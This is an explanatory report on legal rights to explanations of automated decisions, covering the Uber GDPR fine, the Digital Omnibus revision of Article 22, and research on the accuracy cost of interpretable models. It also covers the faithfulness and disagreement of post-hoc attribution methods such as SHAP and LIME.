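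From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The authority found that these decisions involved no human intervention, and it treated their effect as significant because a blocked driver can't earn anything through the platform.

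The authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated deactivations, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next". The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers.

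Uber called the new fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated decisions to remove drivers permanently. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported Uber as saying that it no longer deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The two statements about permanent removal seem to conflict, because the second implies that Uber once did this, and the appeal may have to establish which is accurate.

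Uber also says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers only one of the five years and excludes drivers whom Uber suspended over suspected fraud, so the fine is not as excessive as it sounds when divided among the 126, at about €6.5 million each. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, as the GDPR allows, so that it would be large enough to matter to a company of that size.

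The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after one of €1.2 billion on Meta, but courts often reduce or cancel such fines years later. It doesn't directly help the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The reported violations concern leaving humans out and failing to inform people, not the quality of explanations, so the case offers companies little guidance on how good their explanations have to be.

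Enforcement may turn next to hiring. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has chosen automated recruitment as the subject of its joint action for 2027. Each year, participating authorities examine the chosen topic in their own countries and compare findings. Many rejected applicants don't know that a program screened them, so an inquiry that doesn't depend on complaints could find more than individual requests would.

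### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

While authorities were enforcing Article 22, the European Commission was trying to loosen it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's rules on data, privacy and AI. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package was pitched as saving €5 billion by 2029. The AI Act changes became law within a year, but the GDPR changes are still under negotiation.

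Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission wanted it to say instead that companies may make such decisions in those three situations. The more important proposed change was that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

If a lender's staff used to read every application, a refused applicant can now argue that the lender doesn't need to automate its decisions. The new wording would have ended that argument but kept the safeguards in Article 22(3) and the right to an explanation. The proposal was therefore mainly about when companies may automate decisions, rather than what they have to explain.

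The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse or charge for requests for access to personal data if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. This change could have affected explanations more directly. Uber's drivers used access requests to investigate how the company had treated them at work, and a company might have called that an abuse under the new rule.

The Commission defended its version of Article 22 as a way to make the law more certain. Businesses do have some grounds for complaint, since they can't easily tell in advance whether a court will find automation "necessary". Opponents thought the drawbacks of the Commission's version outweighed any gain in certainty. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

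The member states seem to have had doubts too. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise text in February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to drop both the rewrite of Article 22 and a narrower definition of personal data. EDRi welcomed this. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, called the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complained that the Council was handing more power to regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary.

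The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/26. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). Helen McEntee, trade minister of Ireland, which led the talks, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, was more critical, saying the position protects trade secrets while weakening data protection.

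EDRi's analysis predates the October position, so it does not show how the final Council text treats Article 22 or access requests. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, and the existing Article 22 applies until they do.

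### Whether existing methods meet these duties

None of the three rights specifies an explanation method, so a lender has to work out for itself which one satisfies the law. It could consider LIME, SHAP, a counterfactual or a model that people can read.

Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024), a team of computer scientists and lawyers in Germany, tried to derive requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law: the GDPR, product safety and liability, and the fiduciary duties of company managers. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods don't fully provide them. The main shortcomings were in fidelity and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation. It makes sense that the requirements differ, because a manager who relies on a model has to know how far to trust its output, while a refused customer needs an explanation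 she can understand and dispute.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's duties into three kinds of property: faithfulness to the model, robustness and complexity. It scores each explanation method on these properties, giving more weight to those that the Act requires more strongly. A company could use the scores to choose between methods. But the scheme depends on somebody setting a minimum for each property, and the Act gives no figure for how faithful an explanation must be, so the scores alone don't show which methods, if any, are good enough.

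*The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal experts explanations of a credit decision, then gave them a questionnaire and interviewed some of them. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They also raised the conflict of interest between the company, which chooses the explanation, and the person who receives it. Most loan applicants don't have the experts' training in reading legal documents and would presumably struggle more.

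*An Uninterpretable Right* makes the more basic objection that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are too different for an explanation of one to serve the purposes of the other. This is close to Górski's reason for wanting justifications. The objection has some force against Article 86, under which an employer must explain the main elements of a decision but may have no humanly meaningful reason for the score behind it. It is weaker against the GDPR as the CJEU reads it, because telling someone how different data would have changed her result does not require the model to reason like a lawyer.

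### The UK and the United States

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow solely automated decisions and restrict them mainly when they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. People still have a right to be informed about a significant automated decision, to give their side, to have a human intervene and to contest the result. Under American credit law, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whether an employee or a program made the decision. The applicant doesn't have to prove anything about how the lender reached its decision, but has no general right to learn how the model works.

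## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Neither EU nor American law requires a lender to use an interpretable model, so most lenders will choose one only if it is nearly as accurate as a black box. The accuracy they give up is the difference between the best black box and the best interpretable model when researchers train both on the same records and test both on the same new cases. Several of the best-known studies misstate this difference because they compare a strong model of one kind with a weak model of the other. Comparing a carefully tuned neural network with a basic linear model overstates it, while comparing a well-made rule list with a mediocre black box understates it.

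### What a gap means in wrong decisions

The most useful recent figures come from lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Three matter most here. Logistic regression is a linear model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and it is still a standard benchmark in credit scoring. CatBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. TabPFN-3 is a neural network that its developer trained in advance on artificial tables.

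The researchers' main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | AUC | Share of defaulters caught | Wrong predictions per 10,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 64.8% | 3,335 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 65.5% | 2,869 |
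| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 67.5% | 2,729 |

Out of 10,000 borrowers, logistic regression misclassifies 466 more than CatBoost and 606 more than TabPFN-3. It identifies almost the same share of defaulters as CatBoost, so nearly all of those 466 would have repaid but would be refused by a lender following logistic regression.

These totals, and the differences between them, depend on the threshold. On average 22% of the borrowers defaulted, so a lender that approved everybody would make only about 2,200 mistakes, fewer than with any of the three models. The researchers set each threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines the share of defaulters a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. That makes some sense, since a default usually costs a lender more than a lost customer does.

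The 466 may also overstate the gap, because logistic regression may not be the best interpretable model for these data. Baesens and colleagues did not test decision trees or explainable boosting machines. On datasets with more than 99 usable features, they also merged the features into at most 99 combinations before training, and even a linear model built on those combinations would be hard to read.

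Logistic regression predicted the overall default rate more accurately than TabPFN-3. Its average predicted rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 points on average. A bank that used TabPFN-3's raw probabilities to decide how much money to hold against losses would underestimate defaults by about 140 per 10,000 borrowers. Banks can correct this with a separate adjustment.

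### The cases the debate began with

The claim that interpretable models cost nothing rests largely on two older examples, COMPAS and a set of American credit records.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online who had no particular expertise in criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, including their age, sex and criminal record, and predicted who would be arrested again within two years. The participants' majority vote was right for 67.0% of the defendants, and COMPAS was right for 65.2% of them. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues later found that people did worse than algorithms without this feedback, so the comparison with lay people is weaker than it first appeared.

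Dressel and Farid's other finding, that a simple model can match COMPAS, has held up better. Their linear model used only two features, age and number of previous convictions, and was right 66.8% of the time on the full set of records, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. The three-rule list from CORELS also matches COMPAS in accuracy.

However, COMPAS is only one company's product, and beating it does not show that a better black box is impossible. Stronger evidence comes from a flexible, non-linear model that Dressel and Farid also trained on seven features, which reached only 65.2% accuracy. Since about 45% of these defendants were arrested again, predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time. Every serious method improved on that by only about ten points, which suggests that the records contain little else that would help predict rearrest.

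The credit records come from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO asked entrants to explain black boxes after the fact, and according to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data. Rudin's group tested two black boxes, boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, which were right 72.3% and 72.2% of the time. The seven-leaf decision tree reached about 72%, a sparse additive model with 11 features 72.4%, and a more elaborate additive model 73.8%. Scores varied by about two points between test samples, so the elaborate additive model's lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate, but the black boxes clearly had no advantage.

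Rudin and colleagues regard this as a hard test, because the borrowers all seem to have been high-risk and about half of them defaulted, and they conclude that interpretable models should do even better elsewhere. But their own theory suggests that this was an easy test for interpretable models. If simple models are about as accurate as complex ones because outcomes are noisy, that should be especially true for borrowers whose outcomes are unusually hard to predict.

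Others had reached similar conclusions on a wider range of data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and on the 14 sets of loan records, logistic regression's improvement over that is 86% as large as CatBoost's and 81% as large as TabPFN-3's.

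In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and three colleagues studied two public-policy problems and found no direct trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well people understood it. They measured understanding by giving people tasks, such as predicting a model's output, and found that people could understand black boxes as well as supposedly interpretable models. If that is generally true, giving up even a little accuracy for an interpretable model might not improve people's understanding.

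### Comparing interpretable models with each other

The largest recent study of interpretable models is less relevant to the gap than it sounds. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen methods on 216 real datasets, but they included no black boxes. (They also count four methods twice, once for predicting numbers and once for predicting categories, so there are really twelve.)

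The study still helps in deciding which interpretable model to include in a fair comparison. Billa and colleagues used 137 datasets for predicting a number, such as a price, and 79 for predicting one of two outcomes, such as repayment or default. They split each dataset four ways, tuned every method with up to 50 trials per split, and gave each job the same computing power. In all, they trained more than 700,000 models.

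When the task was to predict numbers, the models ranked in a clear order, with explainable boosting machines first. They were not significantly better than symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom, so a study that used only a linear model as its interpretable example would exaggerate how much accuracy interpretable models give up.

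For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most decisions about individuals, the methods could hardly be ranked. Explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and one old method, naive Bayes, did badly, but the rest had overlapping results. The researchers then tried, mostly without success, to predict the best method from a dataset's characteristics, such as its size and how far the two classes overlap. A lender therefore can't work out in advance which interpretable model suits its data and has to try several. If it tries only one, it may conclude too soon that it needs a black box.

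Trying several interpretable models takes computing time. The program that searches for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary greedy program, and it produced trees that were much smaller but slightly less accurate. The extra time is unlikely to matter to a bank that trains a new credit model once a year.

Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That study included black boxes, but among interpretable models it focused on additive ones.

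### How far the gap varies

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compare interpretable and black-box models in *XNNTAB*, and the gap ranges from almost nothing to enormous. They measure performance by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. XGBoost and CatBoost are black-box models that each combine many small decision trees. XNNTab is the researchers' own model, which they consider interpretable.

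| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk in Germany | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Whether a bank customer leaves | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Whether income is high | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Whether an email is spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| The rating of a car | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
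| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |

Logistic regression scores 0.015 below XGBoost on the German credit data and 0.466 below it on the forest data. A decision tree, which is also interpretable, scores 0.844 on the forest data, so most of the gap there comes from using a linear model on a problem that isn't linear. The same is true of the car ratings, where replacing logistic regression with a decision tree shrinks the gap from 0.616 to 0.042.

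A decision tree that does well on half a million forest records may be far too large to read. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

The same difficulty is greater with XNNTab, which starts with an ordinary neural network. A second network splits the first one's internal signals into a larger set of features, only some of which are active for any one case. A program then looks for a short rule to describe each feature, such as "unmarried, under 32 and without a degree", and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. On the gesture data, this almost closes the accuracy gap.

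But following one decision means reading an average of 19 rules for the credit data, 32 for the gestures and 115 for the forests. The rules are also incomplete. Of those listed for predicting income, the best covers 82% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and the worst covers 24%. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always find a rule. Whether XNNTab has closed the gap depends on how strictly one defines "interpretable".

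### Whether tabular foundation models have widened the gap

For about a decade, boosted trees such as XGBoost were the leading black-box models for tables of data. Tabular foundation models now outperform them on many tasks. A developer trains one large network on a huge number of artificial tables. A bank, for example, can then give the network its records of past borrowers and a new applicant's details, and the network returns a prediction without further training. Prior Labs, which develops one such model, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that these models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks.

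Independent results mostly agree. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 datasets. Results on medical data are mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a rival model called TabICL scores higher than XGBoost at predicting diabetes (0.845 to 0.828) and heart disease (0.904 to 0.885), but lower on records from two large intensive-care databases, MIMIC (0.800 to 0.819) and eICU (0.771 to 0.792).

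The accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models has grown, at least in lending. In tests by Baesens and colleagues, logistic regression scored 3.5 AUC points below CatBoost and 5.0 points below the newer TabPFN-3, which beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost is modest. The researchers estimate a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better by more than one AUC point and a 43% probability that the two are practically equal.

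TabPFN-3's advantage is largest when a lender has few records. With 750 borrowers, it scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. Before foundation models, a small lender gained almost nothing by replacing a readable model with boosted trees. Now it gains nearly three points by switching to a foundation model. The results are similar when defaults are rare. With one default in 400 loans, logistic regression (0.689) beat CatBoost (0.683), but TabPFN-3 reached 0.718.

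Foundation models are also harder to interpret than the models they replace. The bank applies a general network with 53 million parameters to its past records, rather than fitting a formula to its own customers. But TabPFN-3's last step calculates the probability as a weighted average of past outcomes, so a lender could in principle list the past borrowers who counted most. The list wouldn't explain why the network rated them as similar to the applicant. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) pursues a related idea, since kernel regression predicts a case from a weighted average of the outcomes of similar ones.

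None of these studies compares a foundation model with the best available additive model or small tree, so the size of the new gap is uncertain.

### When to expect a gap

Noise limits how much any model can improve on a simple one. Suppose 13% of loan outcomes can't be predicted from the bank's records, as with the applicants who each have an 87% chance of repaying. A black box can correct only the simple model's avoidable mistakes, so if a rule list is wrong about 16% of applicants, no black box can beat it by more than three percentage points. Nobody can observe the unavoidable error directly, but when very different methods all reach about the same score, as they did on the COMPAS and FICO data, they are probably close to the limit. XGBoost scores above 0.94 on the forest and car data, so the gap between it and a poor model can be much larger there.

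Strong interactions between features also affect accuracy, mainly in models that can't represent them. The car ratings come from explicit rules that combine price, safety and other features. Under these rules, a car with poor safety is unacceptable however cheap it is. A linear model can't express this because it would let a low price compensate for poor safety, but a decision tree can, so the accuracy gap nearly disappears when the analyst uses a tree.

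Interpretable models have more lasting trouble with raw inputs. The gesture data record how fast people's hands and wrists were moving, and no single measurement means much. On these data, the decision tree scores 0.448, against 0.638 for XGBoost. In the spam data, someone had already converted each email into counts of particular words and characters, and logistic regression scores within 0.036 of XGBoost.

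Text and images are the extreme case, because a single pixel or word carries so little information. Baesens and colleagues call deep learning's lead in language and computer vision uncontested, and Rudin accepts it too. The main attempt to make image models both accurate and interpretable is the part-matching network that Rudin describes. When Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced it in 2019, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate at identifying bird species than the ordinary networks they had built it on. This loss is fairly small, but such a network still relies on a black box to determine which parts look alike.

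An employer could extract years of experience and qualifications from a résumé and feed them to a small additive model. This would discard any other information in the résumé, and nobody can say in general how much that would affect accuracy. If the employer uses a language model for the extraction, part of the decision again depends on a black box.

### The economists' case for auditing instead

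Even if the accuracy gap is small on average, requiring every lender to use simple models could be a poor way to get fair lending. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that a regulator can often do better by allowing black boxes and checking them for the particular problem it cares about.

They imagine a regulator and a lender who want somewhat different things. The lender wants accurate predictions. The regulator wants accuracy too, but also wants the average scores of minority and majority applicants to be closer together. The regulator can't take in a complex model, only a summary of how its scores vary with a few features. It has two options:

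1. Require a linear model with a few features, which the regulator can understand and control completely.
2. Allow any model, but require the summary to match what the regulator would want.

Let f be the lender's ideal model and p the regulator's. For any function g, let U(g) be the part of g that a weighted sum of a few features can't capture, measured as an average squared error. The second option is better for the regulator if and only if

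U(f − p) < U(p)

The left side is the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is the accuracy lost by using a simple model. If the two parties want nearly the same thing, the left side is close to zero and the regulator should allow black boxes. A simple model is the better choice if the disagreement is large and intricate, or if a simple model would predict almost as well as a black box.

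The theory also helps identify which features to check. Suppose a hiring model uses college degrees and gaps in employment, and degrees explain more of the scores. A general-purpose explanation would report on degrees. But if women have more gaps than men, a company worried about sex discrimination should look at how the model treats gaps, even though they matter less overall. Blattner and colleagues call an explanation designed for a specific concern like this a targeted explainer. When the concern is group differences, it uses the features that best predict a person's group.

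They tested this on about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables from each person's credit file. The complex models were boosted trees, and the simple ones were linear models with five variables. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome.

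| What the regulator allows | Error | Majority's lead in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, no check | 0.0934 | 4.5 points |
| Simple model, chosen by the lender | 0.1103 | 1.8 points |
| Simple model, chosen by the regulator | 0.1142 | 1.0 point |
| Any model, general check | 0.1025 | 0.9 points |
| Any model, targeted check | 0.1031 | about zero |

With the targeted check, the black box was more accurate than the simple models and fairer by this measure, so the lender and the regulator would both prefer it. Blattner and colleagues found much the same when the regulator cared about losses in a recession. That test was more artificial, because they assumed 50,000 previously rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad ones.

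The paper's own figures give defenders of interpretable models a good reply. A linear model that used all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959. About 85% of the accuracy lost by the lender's simple model therefore came from limiting it to five variables, and only about 15% from using a linear model instead of boosted trees. A logistic regression on all the variables had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.867 for boosted trees, a far smaller gap than Baesens and colleagues found on their loan data. The economists had prepared their variables carefully, for instance by taking logarithms of balances and marking missing values, which may have helped the linear models.

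This reply is only partly convincing, because nobody can read 518 coefficients at once. Blattner and colleagues also repeated the comparison with ten and twenty variables and report that their conclusions held. But they did not test additive models with curves or optimised trees, which are the models Rudin recommends. Their results are good evidence against strictly limiting the number of variables in a linear model, but much weaker evidence against interpretable models in general.

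The targeted check is also hard for a regulator to carry out. The regulator in the study first builds its own ideal model from the same data to learn what the summary should look like, and few real regulators could do that for every lender. The regulator must also know in advance which problem to look for. An auditor checking for racial gaps would not notice that a model had learned to penalise people who change their phone number.

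The check does not directly help an applicant who has been refused. It might make the lender fairer on average to people like her, but it would not tell her why she was refused or whether the lender had her income right. She would still need an explanation of her own case, which has to come from a separate method if the model is a black box.

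## Whether explanations of black boxes are true to the model

When a separate method produces the explanation, the applicant needs it to be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model reached its output. A surrogate model with high fidelity closely matches the original model's outputs, but its explanation may still be unfaithful, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons.

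To check an explanation directly, a researcher needs a correct one to compare it with, which is hard to get even for the invented lender, whose formula is known. Near the applicant's figures, either a thousand euros more income or a thousand euros less debt raises her score by one point, so a method that reports slopes would rank income and debt as equal. Her Shapley values, −10 for debt and −4 for income, rank debt higher. Both results are correct, but the slopes describe what a small change would do, while the Shapley values describe what sets her apart from the reference person.

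*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares explaining a black box to sorting data into clusters, where there is often no single right grouping. Researchers can reject an explanation method that ignores the model altogether, but they can't always say which of two sensible methods is more correct. Even when methods agree, they could all be wrong.

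### Tests with a known answer

One way around the problem is to use artificial data generated from a known formula. In a benchmark from May 2026, Katakam generated three kinds of dataset, each with 5,000 records and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. In the first kind the outcome depended on weighted sums, in the second mostly on curves such as squares and sines, and in the third mostly on features multiplied together. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset, explained its predictions with five attribution methods, and compared the results with attributions worked out from the formula.

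The table shows the share of its total weight that each method gave to features that had no effect on the outcome. Spreading the weight evenly over all 20 features would give 75% to those features on the first two kinds of data and 70% on the third.

| Method | Weighted sums | Curves | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
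| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Slope times value | 30% | 46% | 54% |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. It multiplies each feature's slope by the feature's distance from the average, after filtering out slopes that look like noise. It did best overall here, but LIME was slightly better at picking out the most important features in the weighted sums, which makes sense because LIME fits a linear model. LIME did worst on the other two kinds of data.

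These figures probably make the methods look less faithful than they are. Katakam scored the methods against the formula that generated the data, not against the network they were explaining. On the two harder kinds of data, the networks fitted every training record, including the random errors Katakam had added, so they had probably learned to use some irrelevant features. A method that accurately reported this would score lower. Katakam also defined the correct attribution as slope times distance from the average. This resembles the AGOP-IxG calculation, but it also resembles the plain "slope times value" method, which did poorly.

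### Tests that remove features

Researchers can test an explanation method on real data by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's performance drops, as Bodria and colleagues did. They also describe the reverse test, which adds features one at a time, from least to most important, and checks whether performance keeps improving.

A test called ROAR removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and trains a new model after each removal, so that no model is judged on records unlike those it learned from. Katakam applied it to income records for 45,222 people and records of 30,000 credit card customers, replacing the top-ranked features with their averages. The five explanation methods were almost tied. On the income data, Integrated Gradients came narrowly first and AGOP-IxG last. On the credit card data, LIME came narrowly first and AGOP-IxG third.

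On the income data, removing the top 5 to 10% of features briefly raised the network's accuracy, from 81.5% to about 82%, for four of the five methods. Katakam attributes this to overlapping features in the data, which let the new network use others instead. This exposes a weakness of ROAR, which tests whether a model can do without a feature, not whether the original model used it. ROAR also averages the attributions over everyone, so a method could pass and still be wrong about one refused applicant.

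### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of disagreement between attribution methods, reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

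Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets, checking whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. On COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings that ran in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which has 20 features, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs.

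Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. But an American lender must tell applicants its principal reasons for refusing them credit, and these results suggest that its choice of explanation method could change which reasons it gives.

The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about which explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because explanations matter most when a model does something unexpected. The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or don't know how to. That is 12 of the 14 participants who said they had encountered such disagreements in their own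 work.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare developers some confusion, but the methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that some instability is unavoidable when features are correlated. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together, and equally accurate models can rely mainly on either. If the lender retrains and the new model relies on the other feature, the ranking of the two has to change or it will be wrong about one of the models. The lender can avoid this only by leaving income and rent unranked. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) takes a similar approach, giving one score to a group of correlated features, and proves that this can work where separate scores fail.

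### A proof that some questions have no reliable answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether people can use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. For example, would a slightly higher income raise the applicant's score? They proved that no rule for reading the answer off a SHAP or Integrated Gradients value is guaranteed to beat random guessing, under these conditions:

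1. The attributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average score of a reference group. If the model simply adds up a separate score for each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's part.
2. The feature can take a range of values around the person's own, and some of the reference group fall outside the range in question.
3. The model could be any member of a flexible class, one that allows any behaviour near the person together with simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models don't.
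4. The user knows nothing else about the model.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and SHAP compares an applicant who earns 38 with a reference customer who earns 60. The applicant's score is 50 and the customer's is 60, so the SHAP value of her income must be −10. In one model, the score climbs steadily between the two incomes. In another, it dips to 48 at an income of 40 before climbing to 60. Earning 2 more would raise her score in the first model and lower it in the second, yet the SHAP value is −10 in both.

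The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both, because the model's scores far from her can vary to give the required total. So if a reading rule has at least a 70% chance of recognising a rising score in every model that has one, it also has at least a 70% chance of reporting a rise for some models whose scores fall.

Even given the theorem, SHAP values correctly divide up the gap between the applicant and the reference group. The mistake is to use them to predict the effect of a change. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and trained models might rarely behave like the one with the dip. It doesn't cover LIME, counterfactuals that a program finds by running the model, or slopes, which give the right answer for a small enough change.

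To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, then changed the feature to check. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

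LIME beat SHAP on some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests but usually lost to it in Katakam's. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Bilodeau and colleagues tested predictions about small changes to the network's inputs, while Katakam tested how much each feature contributed compared with an average record. A developer therefore has to say what the explanation is for before asking which method is most faithful.

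### When the explainer has something to lose

A developer looking for bugs wants the most accurate explanation available, but a lender writing to an applicant who might sue has no such incentive. Bordt and colleagues call the lender's situation adversarial and argue that post-hoc explanations can't serve the law's purposes there. Since no explanation is uniquely correct, the lender can choose the method, its settings, the comparison group and even the model, and defend each choice as reasonable.

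The same prediction can have many different explanations. In German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. The most worrying result comes from breast cancer data, where the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random diagnoses. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model itself is sensible.

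Some of these examples are compatible with true explanations. All 100 counterfactuals may be true, in which case the danger is that the lender picks the one that suits it, as Barocas and colleagues feared. Two different models should also be expected to have different explanations. But other researchers have shown that an operator who wants to mislead can produce explanations that hide how a model behaves.

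An outside examiner might catch this, but Bordt and colleagues think she would have little use for the lender's explanations. To check them, she must be able to run the model on cases of her own, and then she can test it for discrimination directly. This is good advice for a regulator, but like the audits that Blattner and colleagues propose, direct testing doesn't help a refused applicant, and the examiner has to know what to test for. Ribeiro and colleagues learned from LIME that their classifier relied on the word "Posting", which few people would have thought to check.

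Defenders of post-hoc explanation have three replies. One is that a regulator could prescribe the same method, settings and comparison group for every lender. Bordt and colleagues accept that there are principled ways to choose some settings, such as the width that LIME uses. The prescribed method wouldn't be uniquely correct, but lenders could no longer choose whichever method made them look best. They would still choose the model, which also affects the explanation.

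Lenders could also report how uncertain an explanation is. If LIME gives different weights each time it samples new made-up applicants, the lender can report a range. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing instability. But the range covers only the variation within one method, so it wouldn't show the applicant that a different method would have put another feature first.

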